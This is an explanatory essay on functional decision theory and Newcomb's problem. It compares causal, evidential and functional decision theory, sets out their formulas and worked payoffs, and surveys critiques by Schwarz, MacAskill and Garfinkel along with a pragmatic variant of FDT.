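# Functional decision theory and Newcomb's problem: judging a decision theory by its definition or by its results

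## Newcomb's problem and the two ways of judging an answer to it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the part of philosophy that studies how a person should choose, given what she wants and believes. The physicist William Newcomb invented it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent must take either one box or two after a reliable predictor of her choice has settled what one of the boxes contains. Two principles that work well enough in ordinary life give opposite answers, and philosophers have never agreed on which to give up. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, set out functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017. FDT recommends taking one box, and its defenders give two different kinds of reason for that answer. One is that FDT correctly describes what it is to choose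 rationally, and the other is that agents who follow it end up with more of what they want.

### The boxes and the predictor

An agent faces two boxes. One is clear and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor studied her and put the million in the opaque box if and only if he expected her to take only that box. He has made many such predictions, and 99% of them were right. He has now left, and the contents of the boxes are fixed. The agent knows all of this.

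The 99% figure comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which also uses dollars to represent utility, or how much the agent values an outcome. Nozick gave no figure. Schmidtz and Wright point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that Nozick's agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor and that both of his boxes are opaque. Making one box clear doesn't change the structure of the problem.

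Most people who hear the problem think the answer is obvious, but Nozick found that they split almost evenly, "with large numbers thinking that the opposing half is just being silly". Benford (2010), who worked with Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. Martin Gardner's column about the problem in *Scientific American* brought him more mail than any other.

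### Two sums that disagree

Decision theorists usually score an option by its expected utility. They list its possible outcomes, multiply the utility of each by its probability, and add up the results. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology*, a blog essay, illustrates this with a walk on a day when the chance of rain is 20%. A dry walk is worth 10 without an umbrella and 8 with one, and a wet walk is worth −5 without an umbrella and 2 with one. Leaving the umbrella at home scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, and taking it scores 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, so leaving it at home is slightly better.

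That sum uses the same probability of rain for both options, since carrying an umbrella has no bearing on the weather. In Newcomb's problem, the dispute is over whether the agent should use the same probability that the opaque box is full for both options, or a different one for each.

Suppose she uses a different one for each. If she takes one box, the predictor very probably foresaw it, so the chance that the box is full is 99%. If she takes both, he very probably foresaw that too, and the chance is only 1%. The sums are:

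- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One-boxing wins by a wide margin. With these prizes, it comes out ahead by this calculation even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss, as long as his accuracy is above 50.05%.

Now suppose she reasons that the money is already in the box or already missing, and that her choice cannot move it. Call the probability that the box is full *p*, whatever it may be, and use it for both options:

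- one box: *p* × $1,000,000
- two boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever the value of *p*, so the agent does not need to know how accurate the predictor is.

The argument for two boxes does not really need probabilities at all. An option *dominates* another if it does better in every possible state of the world, and two-boxing dominates when the states are the two predictions that the predictor might have made:

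| | He predicted one box | He predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Dominance reasoning is safe, though, only if the states are independent of the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and so does not study. His mistake is to treat the result as settled when studying would make passing more likely.

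Schmidtz and Wright show how much hangs on this by drawing the table a second time, with different columns:

| | His prediction is correct | His prediction is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither choice dominates in this table, and a 99% chance of being in the left-hand column makes taking one box look like the only sensible choice. Yet both tables describe the same boxes and prizes. Which table should guide the agent depends on what "independent" means. The columns of the earlier table are causally independent of her choice because it does not cause the prediction, whereas the student's exam result did depend on what the student did. But her choice is excellent evidence about the prediction, so the columns are not evidentially independent of it.

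### Three theories and their verdicts

An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the highest expected utility given that the agent chooses it. An agent following functional decision theory chooses as if it were setting the output of the mathematical function it computes in deciding, everywhere that function is computed.

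A follower of CDT takes both boxes, because her choice doesn't affect what is in the opaque box and taking both adds $1,000. A follower of EDT takes only the opaque box, because she expects $990,000 if she does and $11,000 if she takes both.

A follower of FDT also takes one box, and her figures are the same as EDT's, but she reasons differently. She thinks of her decision as the output of a fixed function applied to her beliefs and goals. In working out what she would do, the predictor has in effect computed the same function, much as two working calculators give the same answer to a sum without any signal passing between them. She therefore does not imagine her answer changing while the prediction stays the same. The opaque box is 99% likely to be full if the function outputs "one box" and 99% likely to be empty if it outputs "two boxes".

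EDT and FDT give different answers when the predictor relies on something other than the agent's reasoning. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a critique by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, describes a predictor who checks only for a gene that people who take two boxes tend to carry. If an agent doesn't know whether she has the gene, EDT recommends taking one box because that choice suggests she lacks it. FDT recommends taking both, because the gene doesn't compute anything and her choice can't change whether she has it.

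### When the agent can see the money

In a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, FDT gives a different answer from both of its rivals. The setup is the same, except that the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor filled the second one if he expected her to leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing both boxes full*, and otherwise he left it empty. She sees that both are full.

When the agent can see the million, CDT and EDT both tell her to take both boxes, for $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. EDT recommended one-boxing when she couldn't see into the box because her choice was evidence of what it contained. Now that she can see the million, her choice is no longer evidence of anything she cares about, so EDT tells her to take the extra $1,000.

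Under FDT, she still takes one box. She considers the result of each answer her decision function might give to the input "both boxes full", including the cases where she would never have received that input. If the answer is "one box", then 99% of the time the predictor fills the box and she gets $1,000,000. The other 1% of the time she sees that it is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000, so her average is $990,010. If the answer is "two boxes", then 99% of the time she finds the box empty and gets $1,000, and 1% of the time she finds it full and gets $1,001,000, for an average of $11,000. She therefore leaves the visible $1,000 behind, although she is certain that she could take it without losing anything.

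Many people who would take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem would take both boxes if it were transparent. Schmidtz and Wright are among them. They would take only the opaque box if all they knew was that one-boxers average far more than two-boxers, and they could not rule out that the choice somehow influences the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that two-boxing is the most common view of the transparent case, but they still favor one-boxing.

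### A true definition, or something that works

Chris Leong, who writes about counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened if things had been otherwise), touched on how to judge an answer to Newcomb's problem in an exchange with a reader. Leong said that the way FDT is framed sometimes gives the impression that there is "a true definition we're just looking for", which Leong considered a mistake. People who are only looking for something that works avoid this mistake. Leong had in mind Yudkowsky's post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), whose moral is that people should change their ritual of thought if it keeps giving bad results. But in Leong's view, this approach too "can only get you so far".

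Two views of what a decision theory has to get right lie behind the remark. On the *definitional view*, a theory is right or wrong as an account of what rational choice is, regardless of what its followers earn. Bentham's Bulldog writes that "decision theories are theories about rationality", and treats the question of which dispositions would be beneficial to have as interesting but separate. Defenders of CDT commonly take the same view of Newcomb's problem. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "One-boxing is irrational even if one-boxers prosper", because the problem is unusual in rewarding irrationality. Someone who holds the definitional view still needs grounds for preferring one account to another, and can look for them in judgments about particular cases or in general principles. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique that grew out of a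 referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, mentions the best-known arguments from principle, the representation theorems, which prove that the norm of maximising expected utility follows from more basic constraints on rational preference.

On the *performance view*, the reason to prefer a decision theory is that agents who follow it do better over a set of problems or worlds. The familiar taunt to two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?", draws on this view. Yudkowsky and Soares also draw on it, describing their main argument for FDT as simply that it gets better results across a range of dilemmas. They suggest it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were not the one that produces the best outcomes, since loving parents would then have to hide the textbooks from their children.

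The definitional and performance views can each support either one-boxing or two-boxing. In the same paper in which they appeal to performance, Yudkowsky and Soares also call FDT "the normative principle for action". That phrase presents FDT as the correct account, and someone could accept FDT for that reason without caring about its results. A person who judges by results might side with CDT because, as Schwarz observes, anyone who already faces the clear boxes, full or empty, fares better by taking both.

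Critics and defenders of FDT each suspect the other side of changing the subject. When Bentham's Bulldog's critique appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader replied that its author was welcome to "define your way to victory". *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a more conciliatory answer to the critique, says that critics judge the branch (the situation the agent is actually in), while defenders judge the policy that covers all the branches. It adds that the word "rational" does not settle which side is correct.

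Anyone who judges decision theories by their results must first make several choices. One is what to vary. If two people face the same full box, the two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more, but if they already differ before the predictor gets to work, the one-boxer comes out ahead by $979,000 on average. Another is which problems to use, since Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a mind reader could pay a million dollars to exactly those people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. When the boxes are clear, the result also depends on when the policy is evaluated, because FDT's policy looks best before the agent has seen the money and costs her $1,000 afterwards. The score might be an average or a median, and Schwarz adds that the ranking can shift with what the agents care about. Finally, someone must choose the set of possible worlds to compare. In *The nature of counterfactuals*, Leong argues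 that whoever chooses them already relies on a notion of what is possible, so the justification is circular.

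## What FDT's definition settles and what it leaves open

If FDT is right because it describes rational choice correctly, its definition should lead to one-boxing even if we ignore the fact that one-boxers get rich. Yudkowsky and Soares give a formula that does lead to one-boxing, but among its inputs is a diagram of what depends on what, and nobody has a general method for drawing that diagram.

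### The formulas

All three theories tell an agent to maximise expected utility, so Yudkowsky and Soares start from a formula that they share:

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) · U(oⱼ)

Here *a* is an action, *x* is what the agent has observed, and o₁, o₂ and so on are the possible outcomes. U(oⱼ) is the utility of an outcome, and Σⱼ is an instruction to add up the products for all of them. The hooked arrow stands for "if she did this". P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) is the probability of outcome oⱼ in the scenario that the agent imagines when she imagines doing *a* after observing *x*. The theories disagree only about how she should construct that scenario:

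- EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)
- CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(F = a))

"Argmaxₐ" gives the action for which the expression after it is largest. P is the agent's probability distribution, V is the utility of the outcome, and E is the average of V weighted by probability. The upright bar means "given". OBS and ACT are variables for what the agent observes and does. G is a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which.

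F is a variable in the agent's model of the world. It stands for the output of the calculation she is carrying out, which is FDT run on the inputs P, G and *x*. (Yudkowsky and Soares write it as FDT(P, G, x) with the inputs underlined.) The self-reference is harmless because she can have a variable for an answer before she knows it, just as she can have one for 6288 + 1048.

The do operator comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a formal theory of causal reasoning. The operation do(ACT = a) sets ACT to *a* and recalculates only the variables that can be reached by following arrows out of ACT. EDT uses ordinary conditioning instead, which can change the probability of any variable correlated with the act. The probability of a full box therefore varies with the act under EDT but not under CDT, where no arrow runs from the act back to the prediction.

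FDT performs Pearl's operation on F instead of ACT. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a companion paper on FDT by Levinstein and Soares, puts this as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The three theories therefore agree whenever the agent's act causes everything that correlates with it. They differ when the act also correlates with something it doesn't cause, such as a predictor's prediction.

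### One box, step by step

In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can't see into the opaque box, so the derivation below doesn't use the observation *x*.

1. Choose the variables: F, ACT, PREDICTION, BOX (full or empty) and V.
2. Draw the arrows that nobody disputes. F leads to ACT, because she does what her reasoning concludes. PREDICTION leads to BOX. ACT and BOX both lead to V.
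3. Decide whether to draw an arrow from F to PREDICTION. *This is the modeller's decision.* Yudkowsky and Soares draw it, on the ground that an accurate predictor has in effect worked through the agent's decision function.
4. Set F to "one box". ACT becomes "one box", and the prediction becomes "one box" with probability 0.99. The box is then 99% likely to be full, and the expected value is $990,000.
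5. Set F to "two boxes". Now the box is only 1% likely to be full, and the expected value is $11,000.
6. Output the action with the larger value, which is taking one box.

Without the arrow in step 3, the box is equally likely to be full in steps 4 and 5. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more, so FDT gives the same answer as CDT.

A comparison with the smoking lesion problem shows how much that arrow matters. In this imaginary case, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them fatal cancer 99% of the time, but smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares, following Allan Gibbard and William Harper, point out that renaming the variables is enough to turn the probabilities of Newcomb's problem into those of the lesion problem. A follower of CDT can reuse her graph as well, and she smokes for the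 same reason that she takes two boxes. A follower of FDT can't reuse hers, because F leads to the prediction in Newcomb's problem but not to the cancer in the lesion problem. She takes one box and smokes, and since the numbers are the same in both problems, the difference between her choices must come entirely from the graph.

FDT treats the two cases differently because of subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function. Two working calculators are related this way even if they are on opposite sides of the universe and were built by species that discovered arithmetic separately. Causal dependence is a special case of this. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays, her note depends on the output both causally and subjunctively. But if her calculator and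 another one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are only correlated, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if she had bought a green one.

Yudkowsky and Soares would like FDT's formula to use an operator that takes any logical sentence and works out what the world would be like if that sentence were true, but they admit that it isn't clear how to define one. The formula therefore needs a ready-made graph of subjunctive dependence as an input, just as CDT needs a causal graph. Pearl has an account of how to learn causal graphs from observation and experiment, but no one has a comparable account for subjunctive dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

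Abram Demski, who works on theories of this family, thinks the contrast makes CDT look better than it is. In comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a 2019 essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, he imagines a robot that repeatedly plays a game against an exact simulation of itself. The robot might learn more easily that it controls the copy than that the two run on different computers and so are causally independent. That seems plausible for exact copies, but most predictors are not exact copies of the agents they predict.

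### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

If FDT returns "one box" when given the facts of Newcomb's problem, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 necessarily equals 7336. Yet step 5 asks the agent to suppose that FDT returns "two boxes" and work out what would then be in the opaque box. This requires a logical counterfactual, and there is no accepted account of which logical counterfactuals are true. Yudkowsky and Soares call this lack "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT". Levinstein and Soares also concede that, to succeed, FDT needs either a more developed theory of logical counterfactuals or a specification that avoids them.

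Schwarz's worry in *On Functional Decision Theory* concerns how to reason from a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians accept whatever follows from one, as when they prove that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one and deriving a contradiction. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so an agent who reasoned this way could conclude that if FDT recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty, and also that it would hold a million dollars. MacAskill has a similar difficulty imagining the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. He gets one with radically different laws of nature, no atoms and nothing of value.

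The formula itself avoids this trouble because the do operator changes F and follows the arrows, without deriving everything that the change would logically imply. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the scenarios that an agent imagines to notes on scratch paper, which can be useful without describing a possible world. This is a fair answer about the calculation. But the arrows now determine which consequences of an impossible supposition the agent keeps, and the agent needs a reason to draw them one way rather than another.

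Yudkowsky and Soares also maintain that the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical", because people already reason well about impossible things. Their example is the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Mathematicians can easily consider what would follow if it were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. But those mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true. An FDT agent has a harder task, because she is almost certain that FDT recommends one box, and hence that the box is probably full, and she must still imagine FDT recommending two and the box being empty.

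Schwarz doubts that the agent's beliefs under this supposition would obey the laws of probability, since the agent presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they rule out. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares say that a representation theorem of the philosopher James Joyce also covers FDT. Schwarz replies that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities. It is also unclear whether supposing that FDT gave a different answer to this problem should change its answers to others. If it should, an agent might choose an act here because a different act would be good in some other situation.

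Schwarz suggests a supposition that could be true: "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem." Some possible agents do choose A, so nothing in mathematics has to change. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered and rejected a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They argue that the predictor has studied the function she actually uses, so she would have to imagine him treating that function as if it behaved like another one, which is also impossible. This objection seems weak against Schwarz's version, because if she had always been a different kind of agent, an accurate predictor would have predicted what that agent would do.

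Schwarz's supposition does lose the link to everyone else who runs the same function, which FDT is meant to preserve. In a case he calls Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have children. If he supposes only that *he* is the kind of agent who declines, his father's choice can stay as it was, and he is free to decline. Schwarz finds FDT's advice here very strange. Someone who agrees has a reason to prefer Schwarz's supposition, but would then need a separate argument for cooperating with their twin.

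Defenders of FDT respond that rival theories also require imagining impossible things. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a CDT agent in a deterministic world can take only one action, yet she still compares several. Schwarz denies that the two cases are alike. When he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines that her decision function also recommends one box, which is not impossible.

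### Which processes run the same function

Even a finished theory of logical counterfactuals wouldn't tell an agent where in the world her function is being computed. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about this. He describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The inner workings of the two machines don't settle whether they run the same algorithm, because that depends on what the sign means to the people who use the foreign one. If it means "negative", the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If it marks positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

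MacAskill concludes that even when a predictor simulates an agent, whether the predictor has run the agent's algorithm depends on how one chooses to interpret the symbols. If instead any mapping between two processes is enough for them to count as the same algorithm, some process in the US economy might happen to match FDT's algorithm, and an agent imagining a different decision would then have to imagine a different economy. Demski agrees that a good account must avoid this result, but he thinks other questions, such as whether an organism is suffering, also require facts about which computations are running.

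A predictor also doesn't have to run anything like the agent's algorithm. MacAskill suggests the predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or might have painted the clear box the agent's favourite colour. Levinstein and Soares accept that FDT takes both boxes against some such predictors. A predictor who looks only at eye colour, because nearly all blue-eyed people two-box, is like the predictor who checks for a gene.

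Levinstein and Soares's treatment of another predictor is harder to reconcile with the definition. Death will meet the agent tomorrow, in Damascus or in Aleppo. He knows where to find her because he has looked her up in an appointment book, but he knows nothing about how she thinks. They hold that if she considers the book reliable, its entry depends on her decision function. Yet a book doesn't compute anything, so "computing the same function" can't be the test that separates the book from the eye colour. The natural test is whether the entry would have been different if she had decided differently. But that is a logical counterfactual, and the notion of computing the same function was supposed to help explain logical counterfactuals.

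MacAskill describes a series of cases. Suppose that some physical process both inclines people to take one box and puts the money there. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking two boxes. If instead a person inspects the process, sees that it will make the agent a one-boxer, and puts the money in for that reason, FDT presumably recommends taking one. Between these cases are people who only partly understand what they are doing, or don't understand it at all. At some point a tiny change in the predictor must change FDT's recommendation, and MacAskill finds it implausible that such a small difference could matter so much. Demski answers that every theory of expected utility has tipping points, because an option worth 0.999 loses to one worth 1. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the values of the options barely change in Demski's example, whereas adding the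 arrow to the graph changes the advantage of one-boxing from −$1,000 to $979,000.

### A pragmatic version

A 2026 proposal called pragmatic FDT, or p-FDT, does without logical counterfactuals and without a general account of when two algorithms are the same. It relies on isomorphisms instead. Two functions are isomorphic if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one turns it into the other. MacAskill's calculators pass this test easily, since one only has to add or remove a minus sign, and the question of what the sign really means never comes up. An agent who follows p-FDT decides in four steps:

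1. **Baseline.** She works out which action CDT recommends and its expected utility.
2. **Search.** She looks for likely isomorphisms between her own decision process and other parts of the world.
3. **Evaluate.** For each one, she finds the best way of responding to her inputs, on the assumption that her choice also fixes what the matching process does. She weights the result by the probability that the isomorphism is real, and otherwise expects the world to behave as in the baseline.
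4. **Adopt or default.** If acting on an isomorphism beats the baseline, she adopts the best one. If none does, she follows CDT.

An agent can use ordinary methods to search for processes that match her own. Identical code on two machines is an easy case. Two programs that sort a list in different ways can match in their outputs, and two negotiators might match only in how they react to a low offer. When the agent can't look inside a process, she can feed it many inputs and look for one where its output differs from hers. If someone claims to be a predictor, she can check his record, including with randomised trials that would show whether he relies on some superficial trait.

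These steps give different advice for different predictors. If the predictor bases the prediction on nationality, the agent takes both boxes, because her decision can't change her nationality. Against a perceptive human with good instincts, she usually takes both and he usually predicts it. Against a predictor who simulates her, she takes one box. If she can tell whether she is inside the simulation, she takes one box there and both in reality, and collects $1,001,000. The proposal acknowledges that the advice switches suddenly, and more than once. The switches occur where a usable isomorphism appears, disappears or changes, and the proposal holds that they should occur there.

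The author also admits that p-FDT fails in one kind of case. An agent following it always acts on the best option she has found, so she will lose to a predictor who rewards her for choosing her second best. She also won't always find an isomorphism that exists, and if she assumed that she could always find one, she might reason her way into a contradiction.

### How much dependence is enough

Suppose that an agent gives probability *p* to an isomorphism between her reasoning and the predictor's. If it exists, the prediction matches her choice perfectly. If it doesn't, the box is full with probability *q* whatever she does. Taking this uncertainty into account for both acts gives:

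- one box: *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × *q* × $1,000,000
- two boxes: *p* × $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × (*q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

The terms containing *q* cancel. The expected payoff of one-boxing minus that of two-boxing is *p* × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when *p* is greater than 0.001.

Ordinary FDT can do the same thing. Levinstein and Soares give a general formula, in a note, for an agent who is unsure which graph is correct:

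U(a) = Σᵢ Σₛ P(Gᵢ) · P(s | doᵢ(F = a)) · u(o[a, s])

She calculates the value of an act on each possible graph Gᵢ by summing over the states of the world *s*, then weights each result by how likely she thinks that graph is. Here o[a, s] is the outcome of act *a* in state *s*, and doᵢ is the do operator applied to graph Gᵢ. If she considers two graphs, one with the disputed arrow and one without, and the predictor is 99% accurate if the arrow is there, one-boxing has the higher value when she gives the first graph a probability above about 0.00102.

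This considerably weakens the objection from MacAskill's series of cases. As the predictor becomes more sophisticated, *p* can rise gradually, and the values of the two acts change gradually with it. The advice still flips at some point, but only where the acts are almost equally good, as Demski said. However, the low threshold is a problem for p-FDT's advice about the perceptive human. If there is even a 0.2% chance that his prediction tracks her final decision perfectly, she should take one box. Taking both makes sense only if she is nearly certain that he is responding to something else about her.

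Taken literally, p-FDT instead compares one-boxing with CDT's own estimate for taking both boxes, *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which makes no allowance for the chance that two-boxing would leave the box empty. One-boxing beats that figure only if *p*(1 − *q*) is greater than 0.001, so *p* must exceed 0.002 if *q* is 0.5, and 0.1 if *q* is 0.99. Once *q* reaches 0.999, one-boxing doesn't beat it even if the isomorphism is certain.

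That could easily happen. An agent who trusts the isomorphism and expects to take one box should be confident that the box is full. Her *q* is then close to 1, so the isomorphism no longer beats the baseline and she defaults to taking both boxes. But once she expects to take both, *q* falls towards zero and one-boxing looks better again. She can avoid this loop by using the earlier comparison, which applies the same uncertainty to both acts.

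### Whether the definition yields the verdict

The best case that FDT's definition settles Newcomb's problem begins with a predictor who runs a faithful simulation of the agent. Levinstein and Soares argue that two instances of the same function must change together, whatever the right theory of logical counterfactuals turns out to be. If they are right, one-boxing follows from FDT's formula. People could also recognise causes long before Pearl explained how to infer them, so the lack of a general method for inferring logical dependence doesn't show that every arrow in FDT's graphs is arbitrary.

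The definition also sometimes leads its defenders to answers that someone seeking good results would avoid. Levinstein and Soares discuss Joyce's Murder Lesion case, in which an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion. Of those people, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of the rest, 10% shoot, and they always hit.

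FDT's definition rules out an arrow from the lesion to F, because a fixed function gives the same output for the same inputs in any brain. The lesion can only take control of the act away from FDT. When Levinstein and Soares fill in the details on that basis, FDT recommends shooting. In the cases where FDT has control, the chance of a lesion is still 0.2, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But in the population Joyce describes, two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, and shooters average about −16.7. Levinstein and Soares accept that agents who shoot may do worse on average than agents who don't, though they could have drawn a different graph if they had been fitting the theory to results.

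The case for judging FDT by its results rests on how its defenders handle the gaps in its definition. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how an agent identifies subjunctive dependence, as long as she imagines the prediction changing with her choice. An account of logical counterfactuals on which the prediction stayed the same would therefore count as a bad account rather than as evidence for two-boxing. Demski is openly willing to treat hard cases as "extra requirements for the behavior of logical counterfactuals". MacAskill objects that until someone supplies the missing account, FDT is more the promise of a new decision theory than an actual one. In p-FDT, the payoffs are part of the definition itself, because the agent acts on an isomorphism only if doing so beats the baseline.

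Philosophers often fit definitions to clear cases, and there is nothing wrong with that. But if the verdict on Newcomb's problem helped shape FDT's definition, the definition can't be an independent reason for the verdict. It therefore matters which judgments shaped it. "If I had decided differently, the predictor's simulation of me would have too" is a judgment about dependence, and a person can make it without caring who ends up rich. If the predictor runs a faithful simulation, that judgment is enough to justify an arrow in the graph from the decision to the prediction. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem doesn't say how the predictor works, so the modeller has to supply the arrow, or at least a probability of about one in a thousand that it belongs in the graph. The isomorphisms of p-FDT are an attempt to define what that probability refers to.

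## Whether a decision theory is a standard of rational choice or a method of choosing

One can read the formulas for CDT, EDT and FDT either as standards of rational choice, which apply even to people who have never heard of them, or as instructions for an agent to carry out. Much of the quarrel over FDT comes from people reading it differently. The fact that one-boxers get rich counts for more on one reading than on the other.

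### Standards and methods

Philosophers distinguish a *criterion of rightness*, which is a standard for judging choices, from a *decision procedure*, which is a method an agent uses to make them. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill illustrates the difference with chess. The winner is whoever first checkmates the other king, but a player with only that rule in mind will play badly. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early.

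Utilitarianism is the familiar parallel in ethics. According to act utilitarianism, the right action is the one that maximises total wellbeing. It doesn't follow that people should make decisions by adding up wellbeing, since they may do more good by almost never lying, being kind to their friends and giving what they can afford to effective charities. Someone who has never heard of utilitarianism could act rightly by its criterion in every decision. Learning that the theory is true could even make a person act worse by that criterion, if others begin to see her as someone who uses people.

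Ben Garfinkel, who is sympathetic to CDT, applied the distinction to decision theory in an online exchange in November 2019. He used two labels:

- **R_CDT** is the claim that a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value.
- **P_CDT** is the procedure of taking only the actions that R_CDT counts as rational.

An agent who believes R_CDT may have reason not to follow P_CDT. Suppose that a week before the predictor studies her, she learns of an operation that would turn her into a reliable one-boxer. She can expect $990,000 with the operation and $11,000 without it. The operation comes before the prediction and influences it, so the extra money is a causal consequence of the operation. Under R_CDT, she should therefore have it, even if it costs several hundred thousand dollars. When she later takes one box, that act is irrational under R_CDT, because she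 is leaving $1,000 behind. Garfinkel's essay *Realism and Rationality* (2019) mentions a similar case with a perfect predictor, and points out that no available sequence of actions is rational by CDT's standard at every step.

He adds that causal decision theorists would reason in the same way about a machine. If an AI system were going to face many Newcomb's problems and couldn't modify itself, they wouldn't give it an algorithm that always chooses the act that is rational under CDT. A person can therefore accept R_CDT and reject P_CDT without contradiction.

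R_CDT recommends adopting a method called "son-of-CDT" rather than FDT. Roughly, son-of-CDT one-boxes when the prediction came after the agent adopted the method and two-boxes when it came before. If the predictor studied the agent last year, changing her method today can't affect what he put in the box, so R_CDT gives her no reason to change it. A defender of FDT in the 2019 exchange found this dividing line arbitrary. In his or her example, a voter who switches to son-of-CDT at twenty will coordinate with friends because of a summer they spent together afterwards, but not because of the childhood they shared. Garfinkel doubted that she would coordinate in either case, since changing herself doesn't cause her friends to vote differently. That seems right, because R_CDT favours a change of method only for its effects.

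### The charge of answering a different question

MacAskill finds that Yudkowsky and Soares use several measures when they say that FDT does best. Sometimes they mean what FDT's followers earn. Elsewhere they mean the average over many repetitions of a dilemma, or what the agent would receive in other possible worlds. Most often, they seem to mean the utility an agent would get over her lifetime if she ran the theory. That is a measure of decision procedures, whereas CDT and EDT are proposed as criteria for assessing acts directly. MacAskill concludes that "FDT is not playing the same game as CDT or EDT", and finds it odd to compare them as rivals.

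Garfinkel makes the same objection. He thinks it makes sense to ask how well an algorithm performs once someone has chosen a measure, but not how well a normative claim performs. Causal decision theorists already know that people who act as CDT recommends tend to end up with less money in Newcomb's problem, so repeating this gives them no new reason to change their minds about which act is rational.

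It is also unclear whether FDT is the best procedure for making choices. MacAskill says he couldn't run CDT, EDT or FDT from moment to moment, because considering every possible action and every state of the world would take him years. He expects the best procedure for any real agent to be a messy set of shortcuts that depends on the agent's circumstances and computing power.

MacAskill therefore proposes to keep causal decision theory (CDT) and apply it to everything. On *Global CDT*, the right act, character, rule or disposition is the one with the best expected consequences. His example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. Defecting can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, for instance because other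 people can tell what sort of person she is. When she cooperates, her act is irrational but the disposition that produces it is rational, so MacAskill doesn't call this "rational irrationality".

### The reply from FDT's side

The defender of FDT in the 2019 exchange denied that researchers around MIRI had changed the question, saying that these researchers care mainly about the criterion of rightness. According to the defender, this is partly why the theory is called "functional" rather than "algorithmic". On this view, an agent's outputs matter, not the steps she takes to produce them. An FDT agent can cooperate with a partner whose outputs match FDT's in the relevant dilemmas, however the partner computes them.

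On this account, the researchers write out algorithms to learn what a criterion prescribes, and academic philosophers do the same. CDT gives no settled answer when Death awaits the agent in Damascus or Aleppo, and James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius responded with step-by-step procedures meant to capture CDT's aim. Philosophers also appeal to performance when they reject EDT for doing badly in the smoking lesion problem.

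The defender also argued that asking what makes a decision good in an AI system and what makes one good in a brain are "two different ways of posing the same question", just as the same rules of arithmetic apply to people and calculators even though they follow different steps. Garfinkel agreed but said he had a different distinction in mind. The point about machines doesn't address that distinction, because the agent considering the operation is human throughout, and "Should I become a one-boxer?" is still a different question for her from "Should I take one box now?"

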